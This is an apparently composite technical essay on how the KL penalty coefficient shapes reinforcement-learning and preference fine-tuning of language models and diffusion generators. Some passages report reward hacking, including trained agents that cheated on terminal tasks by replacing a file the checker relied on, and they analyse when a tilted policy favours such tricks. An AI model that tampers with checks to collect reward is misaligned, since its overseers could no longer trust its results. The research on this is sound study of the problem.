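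Qi and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100 percent accuracy. DPPO came close. Methods without a trust region, including CISPO, collapsed after the mismatch between the sampling and training programs had grown, even though the learning rate was tiny. A method with PPO-style limits also collapsed when it measured the ratio from probabilities recomputed by the training program. DPPO collapsed too when this was the only change made to it. The trust region therefore has to be anchored to the probabilities the sampler actually used.

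Qi and colleagues started from an unstable method and blocked only the updates that penalized a token whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. Blocking these updates, at most 0.5 percent of the total, was enough to stabilize training, but raising the threshold to 0.8 left it unstable. As with an overly large step size, the endpoint still existed, but the threshold determined whether the run could reach it.

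The collapse of CISPO seems to contradict Khatri and colleagues, who chose it as the most robust loss, but the difference in numerical precision probably matters. Khatri and colleagues used high precision in the output layer, while Qi and colleagues trained with a coarse 16-bit format to expose instability. CISPO also collapsed in one of Qi and colleagues' larger experiments, with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

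In another experiment, Qi and colleagues removed the lower clipping limit, the upper limit, or both for tokens with a probability below 0.1. With only the lower limit removed, a small model learned much faster at first, but then its responses lost variety and its reward fell. Removing only the upper limit kept responses varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing both worked best. These results support the idea that unequal limits bias the policy, although the runs do not show where each version would have converged.

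DPPO was also less sensitive to its threshold. Its results were similar with limits of 0.10 to 0.20 on the change in probability, while GRPO's varied more with its upper clipping limit, as in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues. Qi and colleagues found little difference between two measures of divergence, or between tracking one token and tracking the 20 most likely ones. However, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which treats PPO, DAPO and DPPO as special cases of one method, finds that results depend heavily on both the divergence and its estimator. It is therefore still disputed whether a better-designed trust region makes these details unimportant.

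Like a KL penalty anchored to the sampler, a trust region around the sampler moves with the policy, so it does not limit the total distance from the original model. This matters when the reward is imperfect. Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the scores of a learned reward model. After 150 steps, the reward score was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. DPPO also had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a separate test of general instruction following, at 80.9 percent against 77.1. By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but checkpoints after step 150 did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this decline to reward hacking and report the step-150 checkpoint.

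## What language-model runs report when the KL coefficient changes

Each β above zero has its own tilted policy, with a specific average reward and divergence from the reference. Comparing runs that differ only in β therefore tests the theory, if the runs last long enough. The most direct test was in 2019, when researchers adjusted the coefficient automatically during training.

### The adaptive controller

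*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2 models with up to 774 million parameters to continue or summarize text. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. Since the reward, reference model and β determine the divergence at convergence, either the runs had stopped before converging or the seeds had also produced different reward models.

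To make runs comparable, they let β vary in some experiments. At each update, a controller computes the relative error

e = (KL(π ‖ π_ref) − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

and multiplies β by 1 + 0.1 · e. The factor 0.1 is the controller's *gain*. An update can change β by at most 2 percent, so raising it from 0.05 to 0.4 takes at least 105 updates.

The controller stops changing β only when the divergence equals the target, so the target sets the endpoint, while the initial β and the gain set the pace. In the two-response example, a target of 0.474 brings β to 0.5 and B's probability to 0.649 from any initial coefficient. If the reward for B were 2 instead of 1, β would settle at 1 and B's probability would still end at 0.649, so the reward scale no longer affects the endpoint either. A target above log 5 (1.609) is unreachable in this example, and β would fall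 towards zero.

Like the step size, the gain can prevent convergence. With exact two-penalty updates and normally distributed rewards, small deviations from the target die out if the gain is below 0.5 and grow if it is above. Even with a gain of 0.1, the policy usually overshoots the target before it settles.

Overshooting may explain a result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), where the reward in a PPO run began to fall midway through training. The run used a controller that started at β = 0.05. The paper attributes the fall to the policy having moved so far from the original model that the penalty outweighed the reward.

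The initial coefficient can therefore matter a lot in a run of limited length. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched for the best initial value between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded runs that ended with a divergence above 20, which it associated with repetitive text that exploited the reward. If every run had settled at its target, the initial value would have made little difference.

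Ziegler and colleagues also compared trained policies with the tilted policy. They used a 124-million-parameter model, continuations of only 24 tokens, and a known reward from a sentiment classifier. To estimate the best possible reward, they drew many continuations from the reference and weighted each by exp(r/β). After two million training episodes, about 1,950 batches, the trained policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence. Longer training largely closed the gap, which indicates that the standard runs had not converged but were approaching the optimum the formula predicts.

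The comparison works only near the reference, because the number of samples needed grows roughly exponentially with the divergence. A divergence of 8, the target in some of these experiments, gives e⁸, or about 3,000, while a divergence of 20 would give about 485 million.

Developers have since gone back to using a constant coefficient or none. Lambert notes that the TRL library dropped its controller in a rewrite, and that open-instruct, another training library, uses a constant β of 0.05.

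### Constant coefficients

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* also compares constant coefficients of 0.1 and 1 on a 125-million-parameter model, using its own algorithm. The coefficient determined both how far the model diverged from the initial model and where training converged. PPO without a penalty reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence. These results are in the direction the theory predicts, although the coefficient comparison used a single random seed.

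For reasoning models, the sizes of the effects are harder to reconcile with the formula. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, doubling β from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's college physics score by about nine points. Under the formula, however, the tilted policy succeeds more than 99 percent of the time at either coefficient on a pass/fail problem that the base model solves 2 percent of the time.

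Those runs lasted 250 steps, and stopping early could produce such a gap. On the same problem, exact updates with small steps reach 63 percent success at β = 0.05 and 51 percent at β = 0.1 when ηt, the step size times the number of updates, equals 5. This difference would disappear with longer training, so a lower score under a stronger penalty is not evidence that the penalty lowers the success rate training eventually reaches. Test scores also depend on how well the model generalizes, which the formula doesn't cover.

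At β = 0.001, runs that stop this early should barely differ from runs without a penalty, as Jia and colleagues found.

### Recipes that drop or keep the penalty

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to complete tasks in a computer terminal, with automated checks as the reward. Most experiments used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model and ran for 500 steps. The reward often fell sharply after step 300. A small KL penalty made the drop less severe but lowered the reward overall, so the final recipe omits it (β = 0). They don't report the coefficient they tried or show a reward curve for it. Since runs without the penalty were collapsing, neither those runs nor the ones with it had plausibly converged, and the lower reward with the penalty could come from slower training.

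They stabilized training in other ways, by switching from GRPO to DPPO, computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers, and sampling 32 responses per prompt. The instability grew when a task took more than ten turns and was absent in pilot experiments with fewer than five. This suggests that the cause was a mismatch between the sampler and the training program, which a penalty for distance from the original model addresses only indirectly.

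The GLM-5 developers removed the penalty to make the model improve faster, a reason that concerns only the pace of training. Lambert adds that Moonshot's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no reference policy, but he cites no ablation for either family. He also shows a healthy run without a penalty, in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was trained on verifiable rewards for about a million episodes. The reward kept climbing, while the divergence from the reference rose and then wandered. This wandering is expected without a pull towards the reference, and it doesn't show that the policy had converged.

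Other researchers needed a penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training on questions about spatial relations easily collapsed without one, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented this. For pass/fail rewards, the tilted policy at that coefficient multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10,000, so the penalty puts practically no limit on the reward the policy can reach. The penalty probably helped by steadying the path of training.

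*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a different anchor, the sampler. Its GRPO baseline penalizes moving away from the sampler, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without the penalty, errors increased during training when the only reward came at the end of a task. These models were trained from scratch, so they had no original policy to preserve. The paper calls the coefficient β, but it sets only the speed of training because the anchor moves with the policy.

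Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep the initial policy as the anchor but measure distance from it with other divergences. They compute the penalty on samples from the initial policy, so they don't need to run a reference model during training. On mathematics and database queries, the method improved success both on a single attempt and over several, and it prevented catastrophic forgetting on other tasks. They compared it with both GRPO without a penalty and the usual KL penalty, so the benefit depends on the kind of penalty as well as on having one.

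Advice to users is also mixed. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 402*, a guide to the company's training service, lists a default coefficient of 0 but recommends starting at 0.05. It warns that values of 0.1 or more may slow the improvement in reward.

### How a small coefficient removes diversity

A model can also lose variety in its answers while its reward stays high, which researchers call *mode collapse*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents this because the tilted policy gives every response a positive probability if the reference does. This positive probability offers little protection, because it can be too small for the response ever to appear in practice. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that when two responses have equal reference probabilities, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001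 makes the better one about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other.

Much smaller differences are enough. Suppose a prompt has ten good answers, equally probable under the reference, with rewards of 0.91, 0.92 and so on up to 1.00. Most users would consider them equally good. The tilted policy treats them as follows:

| β | Probability of the top answer | Probability of the tenth answer | Chance that two samples give the same answer |
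|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 10.8% |
| 0.04 | 24.1% | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| 0.01 | 63.2% | 0.008% | 46.2% |
| 0.001 | 99.995% | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁰ | 99.99% |

A small bonus for length or format can therefore decide which of several correct answers survives.

For a run that stops early, the row for its effective β applies. A run with a nominal coefficient of 0.001 that has reached an effective β of 0.1 would still give all ten answers. This limits how much of the observed loss of diversity the optimum can explain. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the loss to maximizing average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

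When two answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps them in the same proportions as the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B to output "1" or "2" at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer if the format was correct. They tried several values of β from 0.001 upwards and trained for about 500 steps. Most runs reached a reward near 1, but all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the base model already preferred.

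The tilted policy explains the preference but not the complete collapse, unless the base model almost never answered 2. It also cannot explain the runs that ended on 2, the less probable answer. Plain gradient ascent's bias towards common responses and random drift between tied answers are more likely causes. The reward had converged in these runs, but the policy had probably not reached the optimum.

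Their remedy changes the reward. Among the good answers in a batch, it takes the one with the highest reference probability and raises the reward of each other good answer y by

β · ( log π_ref(most probable good answer) − log π_ref(y) )

This bonus exactly offsets the difference between the answers' reference probabilities. For two correct answers with reference probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, the bonus for the second is β · log 3, which is 0.549 at β = 0.5 and only 0.0011 at β = 0.001. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still received nearly the full reward.

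The gains were less clear on open-ended chat. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and scored it with another. With the usual form of the KL penalty, adding the remedy raised the second reward model's score from 1.28 to 1.45. The average number of distinct answers rose from 3.88 to 4.14, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.24, and a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly.

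A simulation with unequal rewards matched the formula more closely. One group of answers had a reward of 0.75, and another had a reward of 1 but a lower reference probability. The formula predicts that the preference between them switches at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. As expected of an endpoint setting, β determined whether the trained model preferred the answers more likely under the reference model or those with the higher reward.

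### Do verifiable rewards need less protection?

One explanation for dropping the penalty is that a definite check is harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Lambert gives this as a reason for the penalty's smaller role. The claim is plausible for mathematics with known answers, but less so for complex tasks. When Ivison and colleagues had another language model inspect their terminal tasks, it classified 76 percent of the checks as too weak to enforce a correct solution and 11 percent of the tasks as giving away the answer. They then repaired the tasks. They also found a few cases where trained models cheated on test tasks, such as by replacing a file that the checker relied on, but those attempts scored zero.

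A small penalty would not have offered much protection anyway. Suppose a model cannot solve a task legitimately but finds a trick 1 percent of the time, and the trick earns the full reward of 1. The tilted policy uses the trick more than half the time at any β below about 0.22, a threshold several times larger than the coefficients common in training with verifiable rewards. If the model can also solve the task legitimately, the penalty is more useful, because the tilted policy keeps legitimate solutions and tricks in their reference proportions.

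Some training without labelled answers uses the model's own majority vote as the reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that the penalty is weak here because a model can change its final answer without changing the long reasoning before it. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) gives an identity that can be used to calculate the penalty. If responses are grouped by final answer, the total divergence is the divergence between the two distributions of answers plus the average divergence within each group. If the most common answer has a probability of 0.4 under the reference, always giving that answer with the same mix of reasoning as before has a divergence of log(1/0.4), or 0.92. At β = 0.04, the penalty is 0.037 while agreement with the majority rises by 0.6, so the penalty would not stop the model from settling on a wrong majority answer.

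### Does the penalty limit the attainable reward?

The other explanation is that the penalty keeps the model from reaching the highest reward. For pass/fail rewards, the penalty lowers the exact optimum's average reward very little. If the reference succeeds with probability p, a policy that keeps only the reference's correct responses has a reward of 1 and a divergence of log(1/p). The tilted policy is the exact optimum, so its objective value is at least as high, and its average reward is at least 1 − β · log(1/p). At p = 0.02 and β = 0.001, that average is at most 0.004 below 1.

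A neural network may not be able to make such a small change. It raises its success rate by changing behavior that affects many tokens, and the penalty adds up over all of them. A divergence of 0.01 per token over 30,000 tokens totals 300, which gives a reward penalty of 0.3 at β = 0.001 and 3 at β = 0.01. The policy that keeps only correct responses has a total divergence of only 3.9 on the same problem. The penalty could therefore limit the reward a model reaches on long tasks even though the formula predicts almost no loss. The lower reward in *Tmax* is consistent with this, but also with slower training. Distinguishing the two explanations would require continuing both runs until their rewards levelled off.

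This second explanation is the stronger one for long tasks with reliable checks. It is less convincing for learned reward models, where a higher measured reward can mean a worse model. For instance, the penalty or the choice of reference substantially improved win rates in the summarization and general-instruction experiments described earlier.

Developers who drop the penalty still have to decide how far the model should move from its starting point. Ivison and colleagues test a checkpoint every 100 steps and keep the one with the highest score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of terminal tasks. In their recipe, training length and the choice of checkpoint determine how far the model moves, as β would in a converged run.

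## Direct preference optimization: when β fixes the endpoint and when it does not

Direct preference optimization (DPO) targets the same tilted policy but needs no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no sampling during training. It trains on stored comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response is better.

### From the tilted policy to a loss

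Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss by solving the formula for the tilted policy for the reward:

r(y) = β · log( π_β(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z

The unknown Z cancels if only differences in reward matter, as in the *Bradley–Terry model*. In this model, an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If the rewards are equal, the annotator prefers y with probability 50 percent. If y's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73 percent.

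For each comparison, let h be the *log-ratio gap*, which measures how far training has moved the odds between the two responses:

h = log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

The model then gives the observed label a probability of σ(βh), and DPO minimizes the average of −log σ(βh).

In the two-response example, take h as the shift in the log-odds of B. If annotators choose B in a share p of comparisons, the average loss is lowest where σ(βh) = p, which gives

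h = log( p/(1 − p) ) / β

With a reward difference of 1, p is 0.731 and h is 1/β, so the probability of B ends at 0.649 for β = 0.5, as it did with an explicit reward. The KL coefficient β has the same effect as it did there, but the reward scale now comes from how much annotators disagree. If 90 percent of them chose B, the reward difference would be 2.2.

This result needs labels that sometimes disagree, comparisons that cover every response, and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model.

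Even then, β affects the speed more strongly than before. If the log-odds h is the only parameter, one step of plain gradient descent changes h by the learning rate times β · (p − σ(βh)). Near the optimum, each step closes a share of the remaining gap proportional to β². Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore makes the target ten times as distant, and closing the last part of the gap takes a hundred times as many steps.

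### When B always wins

If every annotator prefers B, the loss −log σ(βh) keeps falling as h grows, for every β above zero, so there is no finite endpoint. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that small samples can produce this case even when opinion is divided. For example, if 80 percent of people prefer B, three annotators will all choose B about half the time, and a pair with only one label is always unanimous.

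How far a run gets then depends on β, the learning rate and the number of updates together. For very small steps, the equation for h has an exact solution:

βh + exp(βh) = 1 + β² · T

where T is the learning rate times the number of updates. The table gives h, with the finite target for 73 percent agreement in the last column.

| β | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 | Target if 73% prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
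| 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 44.3 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 21.8 | 45.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 15.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 1 |

At T = 100, the run with β = 0.01 stays closest to the reference, although its penalty is nominally the weakest. A small β shrinks the gradient, so the policy hardly moves. As β rises, the shift grows until βh reaches 2, then falls. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows this pattern in standard DPO training with a fixed learning rate. The paper also shows runs with nearly identical loss curves but quite different divergences from the reference, so the loss can't be used to judge how far a model has moved.

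The pattern may explain why people who use DPO disagree about what β does. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, the reverse of the usual reading. Either reading can be right, depending on which side of the peak a run is on. Adam would weaken the effect, as it does for a change in reward scale.

With many comparisons and shared weights, training can still converge in direction. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, approximate the network by a linear function of its weights and assume that some change in the weights would satisfy every comparison. The change then grows without limit, but its direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest margin over all comparisons. β multiplies every margin by the same number, so in this idealized case it does not affect that direction and, like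 the learning rate, sets only the speed of training.

Real runs also stop well short of this limit, since DPO recipes typically train for one to three epochs. In a GPT-2 experiment with 1,000 comparisons, theory predicts that a few hard pairs will eventually determine the direction. Yet even after 1,000 epochs, the most influential tenth of the pairs accounted for only 40 to 44 percent of the total weight, up from 11 percent early on.

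### A loss with a finite target

Ordinary RLHF has the same problem in principle, because the reward difference that best fits unanimous labels is infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularize the reward model, which keeps the difference finite. DPO can't use this fix because it has no separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the probability of beating a response from the policy that supplied the data, minus β times the KL divergence. (They write τ for β.) If that policy gives A and B equally often and B always wins, B's average win rate is 3/4, counting a tie against itself as half a win, and A's is 1/4. The rewards differ by 1/2, so the tilted policy has a gap of 1/(2β). The loss aims at this number directly:

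IPO loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1 the target is a gap of 5, and training beyond it raises the loss. β is an endpoint setting again.

However, the same β sets different targets in the two losses. With 73 percent agreement and β = 0.5, the target shift is 2 for DPO and 0.46 for IPO. β also affects speed differently. The curvature of the IPO loss as written here does not depend on β, so changing β moves the target without changing the share of the remaining gap that each step closes. The original version multiplies the loss by β, so that share does depend on β under plain gradient descent.

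In a small test, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained on three responses with a consistent ranking, using Adam for 18,000 steps. DPO put all the probability on the top response at every coefficient they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference when the coefficient was large.

### Circular preferences and missing responses

When preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, β keeps its meaning as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO then has the same optimum as RLHF with those rewards. But the fitted rewards, and therefore the endpoint, also depend on how often annotators compare each pair. In the circle of three responses, where each always beats the one before it, the fitted rewards are equal if annotators see all three pairs equally often, and the policy stays at the reference. If they compare responses 1 and 2 twice as often as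 the other pairs, response 2 gets a reward 0.84 higher than response 1. At β = 0.1, that multiplies response 2's odds against response 1 by more than 4,000 relative to the reference.

The DPO and IPO losses depend only on the odds between the two responses in a pair, so neither constrains how much probability goes to responses that appear in no comparison. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that both methods can therefore keep these odds close to the reference model's while the probability of each response in the pair moves far from its reference value.

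Suppose the reference policy gives response A probability 0.79, B 0.01 and C 0.20. People compare only A and B, and 73 percent choose B. With β = 0.25, the target is h = 4. The policies in the last three rows of the table all reach this target and have the same DPO loss.

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Tilted policy, if C's reward equals A's | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
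| DPO from the reference, one parameter per response | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| The same, from a model that gives C 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Gradient descent raises B's parameter and lowers A's by the same amount, leaving C's unchanged. Because A starts much more probable than B, this frees up probability, and much of it goes to C. C becomes the most probable response even though nobody has judged it. Which minimum training reaches depends on the initialization and the optimizer, and in a language model also on the shared weights. An explicit KL penalty on the model's own samples would increase as C rose.

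Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that such losses can have infinitely many minima that assign probability to responses outside the training data. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two sequences of actions. With DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, both sequences lost probability and some sequences outside the data gained a substantial share.

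### Varying β, learning rate and training length

The same 2024 paper contains the first broad test of β in DPO. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia models (since superseded) with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven values of β for each of the three losses, trained for one epoch, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

As the divergence from the reference grew, win rates rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fit to reinforcement learning also fit these results, although a quadratic in the square root of the divergence fit about as well. With a weak penalty, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse while the divergence kept growing. IPO runs diverged less at the same β and overoptimized less.

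β clearly influenced the final divergence, but these were not converged endpoints. The policies were still moving, and the smallest model moved much further than the larger ones at the same β.

Recent work gives the learning rate and the amount of data at least as much attention as β. *Olmo 3* (2025) tuned only these two for DPO, because performance rose to a task-dependent point and then declined. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model used 150,000 pairs and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, while the instruction-following model of the same size used 260,000 pairs and 10⁻⁶. Its loss also divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. For two responses of 500 tokens, this is the same as dividing β by 500, so its β is not comparable with one from ordinary DPO.

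*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning rate and β together for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and tested checkpoints throughout one epoch of about 2,000 updates. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations were 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84 percent of direct comparisons with the worst. The worst combinations left the model with a lower rating than it had before training.

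A β of 0.01, the lowest value tested on all the models, gave the best average score across benchmarks at every model size. The best learning rate depended on the type of benchmark. With β = 0.01, the 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and best on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning at 2 × 10⁻⁶. If β alone decided where these runs ended, this fivefold change in learning rate would have mattered less.

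The best settings also changed with the dataset. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the combination chosen on the main dataset was the worst of nine on a second one, where higher learning rates did better. Mahadik and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to the data. Run length may also have contributed, because the second dataset was smaller and gave only 469 updates. Reaching the same T in so few updates takes more than four times the learning rate. Each combination was trained with only one seed, so small differences between combinations are weak evidence.

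Validation loss was a poor guide for choosing settings. The combination with the lowest loss gave a result about halfway between the best and the worst, and for the smallest model it was the worst one for chat. This is partly because the loss depends directly on β, but even at a fixed β it ranked learning rates inconsistently.

In a smaller sweep that changed one setting at a time, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model with defaults of three epochs and β = 0.1. One epoch gave 69.8 percent accuracy, and three epochs at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave 70.5 percent, which the paper attributes to slow convergence. A fourth epoch at the default rate lowered accuracy on held-out data by half a point. Lowering β to 0.05 gave 71.8 percent, and 0.01 gave 70.1 percent with more forgetting of the model's earlier abilities.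 Too few epochs and too low a learning rate reduced accuracy by similar amounts, as expected if the product of epochs and learning rate matters. However, the differences are small, and a related model varied by 0.6 points between seeds.

*The Viscosity of Logic* tests the endpoint more directly. Two training paths that finished at the same β produced measurably different models, although with noisy labels, full coverage and enough training they should have converged to the same policy.

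### Online and iterated DPO

*Online* DPO draws new responses from the current policy during training and has a person or a model label them. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) show in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* that under ideal conditions this changes only how fast training converges. They assume exact gradients, Bradley–Terry preferences, a separate parameter for each response, and a sampler that can produce every pair. Training then converges to the tilted policy whether pairs are sampled uniformly or partly according to the current policy. After five updates, the bound on the remaining error is 0.07 with uniform sampling and less than 0.000001 with the policy-based sampler. The learning rate in these results is proportional to 1/β², which compensates for the slowdown at small β.

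When the conditions fail, the sampler can affect where training ends. In the circular example, the fitted rewards depend on how often each pair appears, which changes as the policy changes. Online sampling does help with missing responses. Once C has a probability of 0.53, it appears in 78 percent of pairs drawn from the policy, so annotators soon judge it.

In each round of iterated DPO, the current policy generates pairs, a reward model or a person labels them, and DPO trains on the new batch. With a fixed reference and noisy labels, every round has the same target, and more rounds only bring the policy closer to it. If the developer refreshes the reference between rounds, the number of rounds helps set the endpoint, as with any reference reset.

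Unanimous labels are likely here too, for instance when a reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as preferred. The DPO loss then has no finite target even with a fixed reference, but the gradient shrinks as h grows, which slows progress. Refreshing the reference resets h to zero and restores the full gradient. At β = 0.5, three rounds of T = 100 shift the log-odds of B by 8.5 with a fixed reference and by 18.8 with a refreshed one, with the same number of updates and the same learning rate.

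With IPO and the same labels, a fixed reference keeps the shift in log-odds between the preferred and rejected responses at 1/(2β), no matter how many rounds are run. Resetting the reference to the current policy before each round adds another 1/(2β) every time, so at β = 0.1, three rounds, each trained to its optimum, produce a total shift of 15 instead of 5.

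## Diffusion and flow models: how the noise schedule enters the endpoint

DPO and the KL penalty both need the probability of a finished response, which a language model computes by multiplying token probabilities. Diffusion and flow image generators have no similarly easy way to compute it, and the usual workaround makes the noise schedule, otherwise a sampling detail, affect where fine-tuning ends.

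### From noise to an image

Diffusion models and their close relatives, flow models, start from pure random noise, called the *seed* here, and turn it into an image in many small steps. During pretraining, a network sees images mixed with noise and learns to predict the way back to the image. Let t be the time within one generation, from 0 at the seed to 1 at the finished image. A common mixture for flow models is

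state at time t = t · image + (1 − t) · noise

At each step, the sampler may also add fresh noise. The *noise schedule* σ(t) sets how much. If σ(t) = 0 at every step, the seed alone determines the image. Flow models usually work this way, and so does DDIM, a popular sampler for diffusion models. The older DDPM sampler adds noise during sampling.

The sampler compensates for added noise by pulling harder towards likely images. Before fine-tuning, if the steps are small enough, the model therefore produces each image with the same probability under every noise schedule. The schedule only changes how strongly an image depends on its starting noise.

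### Why the penalty covers the whole path

Many paths lead to the same image, and its probability is a sum over all of them. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025), which fine-tunes a generator of crystal structures, notes that this sum has no known closed form. The probability of a single path is much easier to compute, because each noisy step draws the next state from a bell curve whose centre depends on the network. If fine-tuning moves the centre by m and the curve has standard deviation s, the KL divergence for that step is m²/(2s²). The divergence between the two models' paths is the sum of the average divergences at each step.

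This total is never smaller than the divergence between the final images, because the identity for responses grouped by final answer also holds for paths grouped by image:

KL(paths) = KL(images) + average KL(paths to a given image)

*Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses this split to find the optimal policy. The reward depends only on the image, so the optimal policy reaches each image by the same mix of paths as the reference does, which makes the last term zero.

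The derivation of the tilted policy also works for whole paths in place of responses. The optimal probability of a path is its reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled. All paths to the same image share the same factor, so summing their probabilities gives the tilted policy over images. However, this result holds only if training can change the probability of every part of the path, including the seed.

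### What happens when the seeds stay fixed

Fine-tuning normally changes only the network, while the sampler keeps drawing seeds from the original distribution. Training then solves a separate problem for each seed. Write Z(seed) for the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's images from that seed. The final images have the distribution

π(x) = exp(r(x)/β) · average over seeds of [ π_ref(x | seed) / Z(seed) ]

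If Z is the same for every seed, this is the tilted policy. Otherwise, dividing by Z removes the extra weight that the tilted policy gives to seeds likely to lead to high reward. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this error the *initial value function bias*.

Suppose two seeds are equally likely. Seed 1 always gives image A, and seed 2 gives A or B equally often. B has reward 1 and A has reward 0. The reference model produces B a quarter of the time, so at β = 0.5 the tilted policy gives B a probability of 0.711. With fixed seeds, fine-tuning can raise B's share only on seed 2, from 0.5 to 0.881. Seed 1 still gives A, so B ends at half of 0.881, or 0.440.

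| β | B under the tilted policy | B with fixed seeds | Effective β with fixed seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.366 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.711 | 0.440 | 1.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.948 | 0.491 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.500 | 0.91 |

No KL coefficient, however small, can raise the probability of B above 0.5. If the final image were independent of the seed, each seed would give B a quarter of the time before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning would end with B at a probability of 0.711.

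No change in the effective β can account for the bias. Suppose seed 1 always gives a third image, C, which also has reward 1. The reference produces C twice as often as B, and a tilted policy would keep that ratio for any β because the rewards are equal. With fixed seeds, the ratio changes because C's probability stays at 0.5 while B's rises to 0.440.

### How much noise is enough

Suppose an image is a single number, its brightness. Under the reference model, brightness follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation w, and the reward equals the brightness. The tilted policy shifts the curve up by w²/β. With fixed seeds, the shift is only (1 − ρ²) · w²/β, where ρ is the correlation between seed and brightness under the reference. For a constant noise level σ and the mixture above, solving the sampler's equations gives ρ² = exp(−πσ²/(2w)). The table lists the share of the intended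 shift that fine-tuning achieves at convergence.

| Noise during fine-tuning | w = 1 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 32% | 8% |
| σ = 1 | 79% | 27% |
| σ = 2 | 99.8% | 72% |
| Seed and image independent | 100% | 100% |

For one such feature, too little noise has the same effect as multiplying β by 1/(1 − ρ²). But an image has many features, and those that vary most are held back most, so a developer can't correct them all by lowering a single coefficient.

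*Are we really tilting?* (2026) derives the bias for Gaussian distributions with a reward that should shift the mean and narrow the spread. Under any noise schedule that leaves the image dependent on the seed, the mean moves too little and the spread stays too wide.

### Learning which seeds to use

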